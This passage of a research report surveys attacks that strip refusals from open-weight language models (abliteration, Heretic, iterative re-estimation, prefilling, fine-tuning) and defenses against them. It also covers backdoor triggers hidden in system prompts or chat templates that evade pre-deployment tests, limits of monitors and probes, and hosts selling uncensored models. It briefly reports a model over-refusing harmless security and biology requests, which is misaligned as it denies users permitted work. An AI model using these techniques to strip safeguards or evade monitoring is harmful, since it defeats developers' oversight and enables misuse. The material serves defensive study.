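The projection's choice of directions clearly helped against ordinary attacks, but shrinking the weight changes worked just as well against the adaptive ones. Both adaptive attacks targeted the removal of the two strongest pieces, and they changed the weights much less than an ordinary attack did over the same number of epochs. Shrinking those changes further was enough to undo the attacks. The study included no attack designed against the Safe LoRA-style projection itself.

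Shrinking an adapter to a tenth of its size would probably remove much of what its user wanted from it. These adapters had learned only harmful answers, so the experiment couldn't measure that loss. Lee and colleagues measured such a loss in adapters trained on a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples, after removing just enough of the strongest pieces to restore refusal. The repaired models kept 98 percent of the adapter's improvement in predicting reference answers, but only 28 percent of its improvement in writing answers that resembled them.

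## Do defenses built against one known attack hold against its variants?

Repairing a tampered adapter often removes part of what its user wanted. A developer can avoid that loss by making refusal harder to remove before releasing the model. In 2025 and 2026, researchers proposed several ways to do this, most of them aimed at abliteration. They have also run enough attacks to check whether a defense that stops one form of abliteration stops the others, which tests the antivirus comparison directly.

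These defenses work only if the unprotected original is never released. An attacker who can download the original will abliterate it instead, so hardening can't protect models that are already public.

### Spreading refusal over a longer answer

Most models refuse in a short, formulaic way. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that this concentrates refusal in one direction, where an attacker can easily find it. They trained three models on 4,289 harmful requests paired with longer refusals. Each refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, then declines to help and explains why helping would be wrong. They also trained the models on 5,711 ordinary examples, which helped preserve their other abilities.

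After abliteration, the retrained models still refused 91 to 97 percent of harmful questions, compared with 14 to 21 percent for the ordinary versions. The attack was reasonably thorough, since it tried every candidate direction and kept the one that reduced refusal most without making the answers too incoherent. It also did more damage than usual, apparently because refusal had become entangled with other abilities. The retrained Llama 2 dropped from 46.4 to 41.8 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 11 percent of its answers became incoherent.

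These are good results for such a simple method, but Abu Shairah and colleagues tested it only against standard abliteration, on models with at most 7 billion parameters.

### Hiding the refusal signal

Another approach is to change what the attacker measures. Each layer of a model has some matrices that write to the residual stream and others that read from it. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, finds the main directions in which a writing matrix's output differs between harmful and harmless prompts. These directions form the rows of a matrix R. The rows of a second matrix, A, are small random vectors called aliases. The writing matrix W then becomes

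W′ = W + (A − R)ᵀRW

The part with R removes W's output along the refusal directions, and the part with A writes a proportional amount along the aliases instead. Truong then adjusts the reading matrices so that later layers respond much as they did before. The method, AMRA, needs no further training.

Truong scored how inclined each model was to refuse, with higher scores indicating a stronger inclination. On Llama-3-8B, abliteration lowered the score from 10.0 to 5.7 without the defense and from 10.2 to 7.8 with it. On Gemma-2-9B, the score fell from 7.1 to −16.0 without the defense and from 7.2 to −1.3 with it. But the defense cut Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics from 56 to 34 percent. Truong tested only one attack and acknowledges that a more sophisticated search might find the hidden signal.

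*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) leaves the refusal signal in place and adds a much larger fake one. It edits a few neurons that contribute little to the model so that they write a strong signal perpendicular to the refusal direction on harmful prompts. The attacker's difference in means then captures mostly the decoy. If the refusal signal has a length of 3 and the decoy a length of 30, the estimated direction has a cosine of about 0.1 with the refusal direction, so removing it leaves refusal almost intact.

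With the decoy, standard abliteration succeeded on 1.8 percent of harmful requests to Llama-3-8B, down from 85 percent. One optimization run took about two minutes on a single GPU. But an attacker can repeat the process, estimating the difference in means again after each removal and then removing the new direction too. Within eight rounds, attack success reached 65 percent, even against a version with several groups of decoys.

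Gao, Xie and colleagues (2026) use a related method in *Bait-and-Recover*, corrupting the signal in one layer and undoing the change in the next. They tested it against Heretic, which automatically searches for the best way to remove refusal. While leaving ordinary behavior mostly unchanged, Heretic could lower the refusal rate to 16 percent without the defense but only to 72 percent with it, averaged over four models.

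### Letting the attack succeed and spoiling the answers

Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, assumes that the attacker will remove refusal and tries to make the result worthless. The released model refuses as usual, but after abliteration it tends to give fluent answers with a critical detail wrong. Nothing marks which answers are wrong, and acting on a bad one can waste a lot of time and money.

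Russinovich simulates abliteration during training and teaches the model to give wrong answers in that state, while other training terms keep the unattacked model close to the original. This in effect creates a backdoor that the attack triggers. An experiment with a harmless marker phrase shows why the simulation matters. Models that learned the phrase under simulated abliteration produced it in 0.55 percent of responses before a real attack and 99.98 percent afterward. When models learned it in ordinary training, the rate fell from 78 percent before the attack to 0.14 percent afterward.

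The main test gave eight models hazardous chemical and biological requests. In seven of the defended models, 51 to 90 percent of the answers after abliteration contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models after the same kind of attack. In the eighth, Qwen3.5-9B, the rate was only 20 percent, compared with 14 percent without the defense.

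The defense held up well against other ways of removing refusal. Five variants left between 91 and 96 percent of Qwen3-14B's answers flawed, probably because the wrong answers depend on refusal being gone and not on how the attacker removed it. Other attacks did better:

- By combining details from 64 answers to the same request, Russinovich recovered a fully usable procedure for 8 percent of test requests on Qwen3-14B, but for 62.5 percent on Qwen3.5-27B.
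- Further training on another uncensored model's answers cut Qwen3-14B's rate of flawed answers from 83 to 30 percent.
- Jailbreak prompts don't trigger the wrong answers at all, because they leave the weights unchanged.

This defense also suits defenders who want to keep people from getting hazardous instructions better than those who want to protect unwitting users. Someone who unknowingly downloads a tampered copy may get confident falsehoods. Flawed answers can also be dangerous. An audit found that 6.9 percent of the defended models' outputs might increase the hazard, compared with 1.3 percent of naturally flawed outputs from undefended models.

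### Making harmful and harmless prompts hard to separate

Brugere and colleagues try to weaken the estimate that abliteration starts from. If harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the refusal direction, the difference in means reveals little. Their method, INSEP, measures the separation at each layer as

d = (mean of p on harmful prompts − mean of p on harmless prompts)² / (variance of p on harmful prompts + variance of p on harmless prompts)

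where p = h·r, the position of the activation h along the estimated direction r. If the means are 10 and 2 and both variances are 4, then d is 64/8, or 8. Moving the means to 6.5 and 6 lowers it to about 0.03. Shrinking every activation by the same factor leaves d unchanged, so the model can't lower it that way.

Each training step starts with 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. The method picks the 64 of each kind that are easiest to tell apart, re-estimates r from them, and adjusts a small adapter to lower d. Other training terms preserve the model's original refusals and its answers to harmless requests. Another trains the model to refuse even when the attacker has written the first words of a compliant answer.

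The hardened model can still recognize harmful prompts. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama, the AUROC along the estimated direction fell from 0.997 to 0.488, about chance, but the best linear classifier still reached 0.999. An attacker might therefore remove the classifier's direction instead. When Brugere and colleagues tried this, the harm score, which runs from 0 to 1 (full compliance with harmful requests), was 0.40 on the undefended model and 0.04 on the hardened one. The classifier's direction separates the prompts even at the model's first layer, before any refusal processing, so it seems to reflect what a prompt is about rather than whether the model will refuse.

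### How a broken model can look safe

A harm score alone can reward a defense for ruining the model. Gibberish does no harm, and neither does a model that refuses everything.

One example is latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model to behave well while an adversary disturbs its activations. When Brugere and colleagues applied it to the same small Llama, the average harm score under attack was 0.003, close to perfect. But the model also refused about 87 percent of harmless requests, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 47 to 31 percent. Muhamed and colleagues found even worse damage when they used LAT on Yi-1.5-9B. Standard abliteration never succeeded, but the model's conversation quality score had fallen from 7.9 to 1.0 out of 10.

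To catch such failures, Brugere and colleagues combine several measurements:

composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU)

Coherence is the share of answers that are well formed, directness is the share that address the question, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests refused. Taking the minimum prevents a good result on one of these from offsetting a bad result on another. For the small Llama with LAT, the composite is 0.997 × 0.132 × 0.662, or 0.087. The undefended model scored 0.376 after the same attacks, so by this measure the defense made the model much worse.

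The same problem can affect INSEP. When Brugere and colleagues removed the training term that preserves answers to harmless requests, harm decreased for most attacks, but the composite score fell from 0.88 to 0.49.

### Seven defenses against five attacks

Brugere and colleagues used this score to compare INSEP with AMRA, LAT and four other defenses. Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) teaches a model to refuse while the refusal direction is missing. Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), introduced by Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026) in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, trains a model against simulated abliteration. Representation rerouting (RR) redirects the activations that lead to harmful answers, and Booster aims to limit the damage from harmful fine-tuning.

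Four of the five attacks edit the weights. Standard abliteration removes one direction, and affine concept editing removes the same direction but adds an offset. The self-organizing map attack removes several directions. Heretic runs 200 trials to find the best layers and strengths. The fifth attack, prefilling, leaves the weights alone and writes the first words of a compliant answer for the model.

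The tests covered eight models from six families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Brugere and colleagues trained each defense three times on each model. They ran three of the attacks three times against each trained version and ran the other two, Heretic and prefilling, once, giving 33 harm measurements per defense and model. The repeats show how much results vary by chance in training the defense and in estimating the attack.

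The table gives averages over the models. The last column counts the models on which the defense's composite, averaged over attacks, was lower than with no defense. AMRA did not run on one model because of its architecture.

| Defense | Average harm | Composite, average attack | Composite, strongest attack | Worse than no defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0 of 8 |
| RR | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 | 3 of 8 |
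| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 | 2 of 8 |
| LAT | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 | 2 of 8 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 | 3 of 8 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 | – |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 | 5 of 8 |
| AMRA | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 | 4 of 7 |

INSEP has a clear lead, which grows when the attacker can choose the strongest attack. AMRA has the second-lowest harm but the lowest composite, because it damaged several models. With AMRA applied, only 17 percent of Gemma-2-2B's answers addressed the question. INSEP's weakest result was on Mistral-7B, where its composite of 0.629 was barely ahead of ART's 0.614.

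The ranking of the other defenses is less certain because Brugere and colleagues ran them mostly at their published settings, which may not suit every model. When they tried 100 configurations of several defenses on Qwen2.5-7B, the best configurations raised RR's score from 0.46 to 0.76 and AMRA's from 0.42 to 0.74. Both were still below INSEP's 0.86 at its default settings.

The two research groups also got conflicting results for ReFAT. Muhamed and colleagues found that standard abliteration succeeded only 4.4 percent of the time against a publicly released ReFAT version of Llama-3-8B. Brugere and colleagues rebuilt ReFAT from its paper, and on their models standard abliteration did more harm with ReFAT than without it. Different models and implementations could explain the conflict, but it is a reason to test INSEP independently too.

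### Which variants get through

A defense trained against one estimate of the refusal direction has much the same weakness as a signature written for one file. LAT nearly eliminated harm from prefilling (0.003) and affine editing (0.04), but standard abliteration still averaged 0.44 and Heretic 0.51. Muhamed and colleagues saw the same pattern on Llama-3-8B, where Heretic's success rates were far higher than those of standard abliteration:

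| Defense | Standard abliteration | Heretic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% |
| LAT | 6.8% | 82.3% |
| Circuit Breakers (another name for RR) | 1.1% | 24.0% |
| Decoy | 1.8% | 18.0% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% |

RepBend, which reshapes the model's activations during training, is the exception. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that it spreads refusal across many weights, leaving no small part for an attacker to edit. But it also failed against the attacker who kept re-estimating the direction. That attacker succeeded up to 58 percent of the time against RepBend, compared with 60 percent against ReFAT, 65 percent against the decoy and 75 percent against Circuit Breakers.

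INSEP probably does better because it targets something that most of the attacks share. Heretic tries many configurations, but they all build on the difference in means. Heretic's average harm score fell from 0.82 on undefended models to 0.08 on models hardened with INSEP. The self-organizing map attack doesn't rely on a single difference in means. It was the strongest attack on four of the eight hardened models, but its average harm score was still only 0.11.

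Changing which tokens the attacker reads weakened INSEP more. The attacks normally read activations at the last token of the prompt. When Brugere and colleagues let the attacker search the last five tokens, the worst harm score on the small Llama rose from about 0.15 to 0.33. They then trained INSEP on all five positions, which lowered the score to 0.13 but took 500 training steps instead of 150.

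Defending against variants of a known attack looks a lot like updating antivirus signatures after a new variant appears, except that the developer of an open-weight model has to anticipate the variants before release.

### Attacks missing from the comparison

INSEP has not been tested against an attacker who optimizes a new direction on the hardened model, as Wollschläger and colleagues did on ordinary models when they searched for refusal cones. This is the most important gap, because such an attacker doesn't need the difference in means. The attacks in the comparison also used directions estimated from prompts that largely overlapped with INSEP's training prompts. In one test with different prompts, the harm score on the small Llama stayed at 0.03, so the overlap may not matter much.

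INSEP also reduces separation along one estimated direction at a time. If refusal depends on several directions, a defender might have to reduce separation along all of them together. Brugere and colleagues think their method could do this, but they haven't tested it.

Harmful fine-tuning is a more immediate problem. Brugere and colleagues left it out of the main comparison because it made all the defenses look alike. In a small test on the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the harm score after 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 with no defense. Four of the seven defenses scored worse than no defense. An attacker who can't abliterate a hardened model could therefore fine-tune it instead.

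Kuo and colleagues tested five defenses against fine-tuning on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. All five made fine-tuning attacks less successful but left the model vulnerable to abliteration. ART on its own helped against abliteration but did nothing against fine-tuning. Adding ART to TAR, one of the five, gave some protection against both, but fine-tuning still succeeded 43 percent of the time and abliteration 67 percent.

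## What behavioral monitoring misses and where it cannot run

A monitor can look for harmful behavior regardless of how a model was tampered with, which is useful because an attacker who can't abliterate a hardened model may fine-tune it instead. But the harm may not appear in the outputs that a defender checks, or the monitor may confuse it with legitimate work on the same topic. Whoever runs the model may also not want a monitor.

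### Tampering that doesn't show in ordinary answers

In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested how often an evaluation accepts a system that someone has tampered with. Companies usually deploy a model with a system prompt, tools, documents it can search, supporting software and a final step that processes its answers. Su and colleagues tested six changes, each to one part of the system, and only one of them replaced the model.

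Each version of the system received 120 tasks, such as applying a policy, choosing a tool or keeping a secret, and the test was repeated with three pairs of models and three random seeds. The table shows the percentage of answers that each evaluator accepted.

| Version of the system | Rule-based scoring | Qwen3-8B as judge | GPT-5-nano as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered | 97.6 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
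| Model replaced with a smaller one | 95.2 | 92.9 | 98.6 |
| System prompt changed | 95.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Tools changed | 92.7 | 93.4 | 95.0 |
| Document search changed | 89.0 | 87.7 | 94.6 |
| Supporting software changed | 97.4 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Answers altered afterward | 61.9 | 62.3 | 77.4 |
| Average of the six tampered versions | 88.6 | 89.3 | 94.1 |

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the untampered system got 27.7 percent right and the tampered ones averaged 27.6 percent. To reject all six tampered versions, Su and colleagues had to set the passing score so high that the untampered system failed too.

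The evaluators judged whether each answer was acceptable, and most of the tampered systems' answers were. The change to the supporting software barely changed the answers, so there was no bad behavior to notice. The claim that stronger judges notice less needs qualifying, because both language models also accepted more untampered answers than the rules did. The gap in acceptance rates between untampered and tampered systems was 9.0 points with the rules, 10.6 with Qwen3-8B and 5.6 with GPT-5-nano, so only GPT-5-nano was worse than the rules at telling them apart.

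Asking GPT-5-nano about tampering directly didn't help. When Su and colleagues told it to look for signs that a system had departed from its declared policy, it flagged 54.0 percent of the untampered system's outputs and 52.6 percent of the outputs from the system with a changed prompt.

Evaluation did work when a task happened to test the behavior that had changed. For example, the system with altered answers failed every secret-keeping task. This helps with detecting abliteration, because a defender knows which behavior to test. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) describes a pilot study that sent terrorism-related requests to 27 models. Two were versions with safety training removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests. Su and colleagues didn't test this kind of tampering, so their results apply mainly to changes a defender wouldn't think to test for.

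### Triggers that the tests don't contain

Su and colleagues also hid an instruction in the system prompt that took effect only when the user's message contained a trigger. On the ordinary tasks, the tampered Qwen2.5-7B system made exactly the same decisions as the untampered one. On 58 tasks with the trigger, 81.0 percent of its outputs were harmful, compared with 48.3 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 100 percent for Qwen2.5-14B. More capable models may follow hidden instructions more reliably, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

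They also proved a limit on what any test of outputs can detect. Let ε be the average difference between the two systems' outputs over the test prompts, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For a test with N randomly drawn prompts,

(chance of flagging the tampered system) − (chance of flagging the untampered one) ≤ Nε

If ε is 0.0001, the rates at which a 1,000-prompt test flags tampered and untampered systems can differ by at most 10 percentage points. A test that flags 5 percent of untampered systems could then flag at most 15 percent of tampered ones. If the trigger never appears and the systems otherwise behave identically, ε is zero, and neither more prompts nor a better judge will help.

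However, ε depends on which prompts the defender sees. Someone has to supply the trigger to use the backdoor, so a monitor running on real traffic will receive prompts on which the two systems differ. The proof therefore limits testing before deployment much more than monitoring during use. A guard model could stop an openly harmful answer to a triggered prompt, but would miss one that looks innocent. A backdoor can stay inactive throughout a test, unlike malware that imitated normal behavior, which had to do its damage while the detector was running.

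### Checking identity instead of behavior

Su and colleagues instead list the hash of every part of the intended system and compare the list with what is running. This identity check rejected every tampered system in the main study and identified the part that had changed. It also caught the hidden instruction in the system prompt, which didn't require knowing the trigger. Trying to recognize the model from its answers worked less well. It chose correctly among three possibilities 76.7 percent of the time, and it can't detect changes to the other five parts.

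The identity check also failed a system whose prompt Su and colleagues had only reworded, although all its decisions stayed the same. The check covers only the parts on its list. When the researchers put the triggered instruction in the chat template, which wasn't on the list, the system passed the identity check and behaved normally without the trigger, but 86.2 percent of its outputs were harmful with the trigger. Adding the template to the list would let the check catch this change.

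Behavioral monitoring, like a hash check on a model file, suits an organization that knows exactly which model it meant to deploy. It doesn't suit someone who wants to use a version modified by a stranger.

### Harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic

A monitor can misclassify a prompt even when it is run on the right one. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) studies activation probes, which compute a score from a model's activations and flag the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. Schwarz built the probe from the difference in mean activations between 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones, then set the threshold to catch about 95 percent of another 100 harmful requests.

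The probes did very well on a broad test, with an AUROC of at least 0.996 on all five models. They blocked at most 1.2 percent of 250 harmless prompts. Schwarz then tried them on 70 pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair had the same topic and similar wording, but one asked for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. For example, one might ask for help deploying a malicious program, and the other for help analyzing it while responding to an attack.

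The AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. The probes still caught 94 to 100 percent of the harmful requests, but they also blocked 69 to 99 percent of the harmless ones, including 69 out of 70 on the Llama model.

In 83 to 93 percent of the pairs, the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner. But a monitor needs one threshold for all topics. Suppose a harmful request about malware scores 9 and its harmless partner scores 7, while a harmful request about poisons scores 6 and its harmless partner scores 4. Any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request about poisons also blocks the harmless one about malware.

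After a new threshold was chosen from labeled pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was still 23 to 33 percent. Schwarz also trained three other kinds of classifier on the original data. They blocked at most 21 percent of the harmless requests in the pairs but caught only 20 to 67 percent of the harmful ones.

Vocabulary may explain much of the difference between the two tests. Classifiers that used only words or short strings of characters, without access to a model, had an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.987 on the broad test but only 0.535 to 0.567 on the pairs, not much better than chance. A classifier can therefore score well on the broad test by recognizing dangerous-sounding language, which also appears in the work of security researchers and content moderators.

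The pairs are artificial, and no second person checked Schwarz's labels. A language model agreed with 94 percent of the labels but judged that only 72 percent of the study's 450 pairs had the same form of request. The results don't show how often such requests occur in real traffic, but they do show that a low false positive rate on one set of harmless prompts may not carry over to requests from people who work on dangerous topics for good reasons.

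Two of the five models were abliterated versions, and the probes did just as well on them in the broad test. A host could therefore use such a probe to detect dangerous topics even in a model that no longer refuses.

### Is a guard model a blocklist?

Guard models also learn from harms that people have already identified and labeled. Unlike a hash, a guard can recognize text it has never seen, so its coverage depends on how far it generalizes beyond those examples.

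Schwarz's attempts to fix the problem suggest that retraining can repair probes. Classifiers trained on the matched pairs had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on held-out pairs and between 0.93 and 0.98 on two separate sets totaling 337 pairs. The activations did contain the distinction between harmful and legitimate requests, but the original probe hadn't learned to use it from its training examples. The update required new examples, as antivirus updates do, but it generalized to unseen requests better than a new file signature usually generalizes to new files.

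Schwarz didn't test guard models, but cites a regulatory compliance study by Sadhu and colleagues that did. The guards and probes in that study often recognized general signs of a violation but failed to apply a given rule to the situation. The first version of Lenin and colleagues' guard took a similar shortcut by judging the questions and ignoring the answers.

Models' own refusals have similar gaps. In the pilot study Hadley describes, models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. Hadley suggests that developers built the safeguards around the questions they expected. A guard trained on those same questions would probably have the same gaps.

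When the testers replaced a request's openly harmful purpose with a claim to be doing research, compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent, although the technical content was the same. A guard that reads only the conversation can't check such a claim either. Schwarz recommends also using verified information about who the user is and what they have permission to do, which requires a host that collects it.

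A guard model is somewhat like a blocklist of kinds of harm instead of particular files. Tampering with the model in a different way doesn't get harmful answers past the guard, but asking for a kind of harm unfamiliar to the guard might.

Monitoring may also be getting harder in general. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government institute AISI, reports that several properties that make frontier AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. This finding doesn't concern tampered open-weight models.

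### Who can run each defense

Even a perfect monitor works only if someone runs it. The table shows what each party can do once a model's weights are public.

| Who | Audit the file | Remove directions | Monitor use | Cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | public copies only | not from other people's copies | no | no |
| Model hub | yes | from files it distributes | no | can stop distributing a file but not recall it |
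| Hosting company | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Company running the model in its own product | yes | yes | yes | yes, for its own users |
| Company renting the model from a host | usually not | usually not | prompts and answers only | yes, for its own users |
| Person with a private copy | yes | yes, and can undo it | yes, and can switch it off | nobody else can |

Private copies, in the table's last row, limit both defenses the most. Hadley points out that a private copy requires no account and keeps no logs for a provider to inspect. Such copies are also cheap to make. An AI security executive told NPR that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can run the tools that remove a model's refusals.

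The largest models need far more hardware. Hadley notes that a model with 2.8 trillion parameters is too big to run at home, but describes this as a practical obstacle, not a safety feature. Users don't need their own hardware if somebody hosts a tampered version and sells access.

### Hosts that sell models without refusals

According to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, a Palo Alto startup called Abliteration launched a version of GLM-5.3 in September 2026, a month after the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight original. Abliteration removed the model's refusals by orthogonalization, which means projecting a direction out of the weights.

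GLM-5.3 is capable enough for this to matter. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found that it wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12 percent of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safety restrictions.

Customers don't need their own hardware or any knowledge of abliteration. *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, a page on the startup's site, explains that developers can switch an existing program to the startup's service by changing the web address and access key. Its page *abliterated-model* lists a price of about $5 per million tokens. By default, the company doesn't keep prompts or answers, but it keeps token counts, timestamps and error codes.

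Abliteration also sells a form of monitoring, an optional Policy Gateway that can allow, refuse, rewrite or redact a request, or escalate it for review. But the customer chooses the rules, and *Uncensored LLM API with developer-owned controls* presents this as an advantage over the hidden refusals of other providers. The gateway could help a business control what its employees or users do with the model, but it won't stop a customer who wants harmful answers, because that customer can write rules that allow them.

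The company says its service is meant for defense, but it would be just as convenient for an attacker. Its co-founder says the service lets defenders "move as fast as possible" by modeling attackers, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. There is some demand for such a service. Gizmodo recounts complaints that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology, and Schwarz's experiment shows how easily a filter can block such work.

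Companies other than Abliteration also host abliterated models. Featherless' *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Abliterated* (2025) advertises a model that someone else modified and uploaded to Hugging Face. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* offers abliterated versions of DeepSeek and GLM models from several providers and switches between them automatically.

### Hosts, payment and access as points of control

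Selling access to a tampered model gives other people some control over it, because it runs on the servers of a company that has accounts and bills its customers. Hadley observes that a government can have a closed model withdrawn because it runs in one place under one operator. A government can also have a tampered model withdrawn from a host's servers, though the host can't recall copies of the weights that other people have.

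Even Abliteration's models won't generate text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm, a spokesperson told Gizmodo, so the company can restrict outputs when it chooses to. It could also check its records for unusually heavy usage without reading prompts. Hadley proposes that hosts check the customers who run stripped models at scale.

In the United States, though, little obliges them to do so. Gizmodo reports that no federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models, and that the government's voluntary pre-release safety checks exempt open-source models. Abliteration operates openly from California, so Hadley's worry about hosts in permissive countries applies to the United States too.

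Payment companies could also refuse to serve these hosts. Law360's *3 Firms Steer $7.5B Stripe, OpenRouter's AI Gateway Deal* reports that Stripe, which processes online payments, has agreed to buy OpenRouter, a service that directs customers' requests to different models. The deal would give one company influence over both payments and access to models. But there is apparently no public case of a payment company cutting off a host for selling abliterated models, so this defense remains unproven.

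Removing models from hubs can make misuse less convenient. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering the results to everyone is a different matter. The effect may not last. NPR reports that the developer of Heretic is working to keep his tool available if hubs take abliterated models down. Closing one host has a similar weakness when a router can send its customers to another.

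These controls should work best for the largest models, which few organizations can afford to run. They do little about a small model that someone has already downloaded to a laptop.
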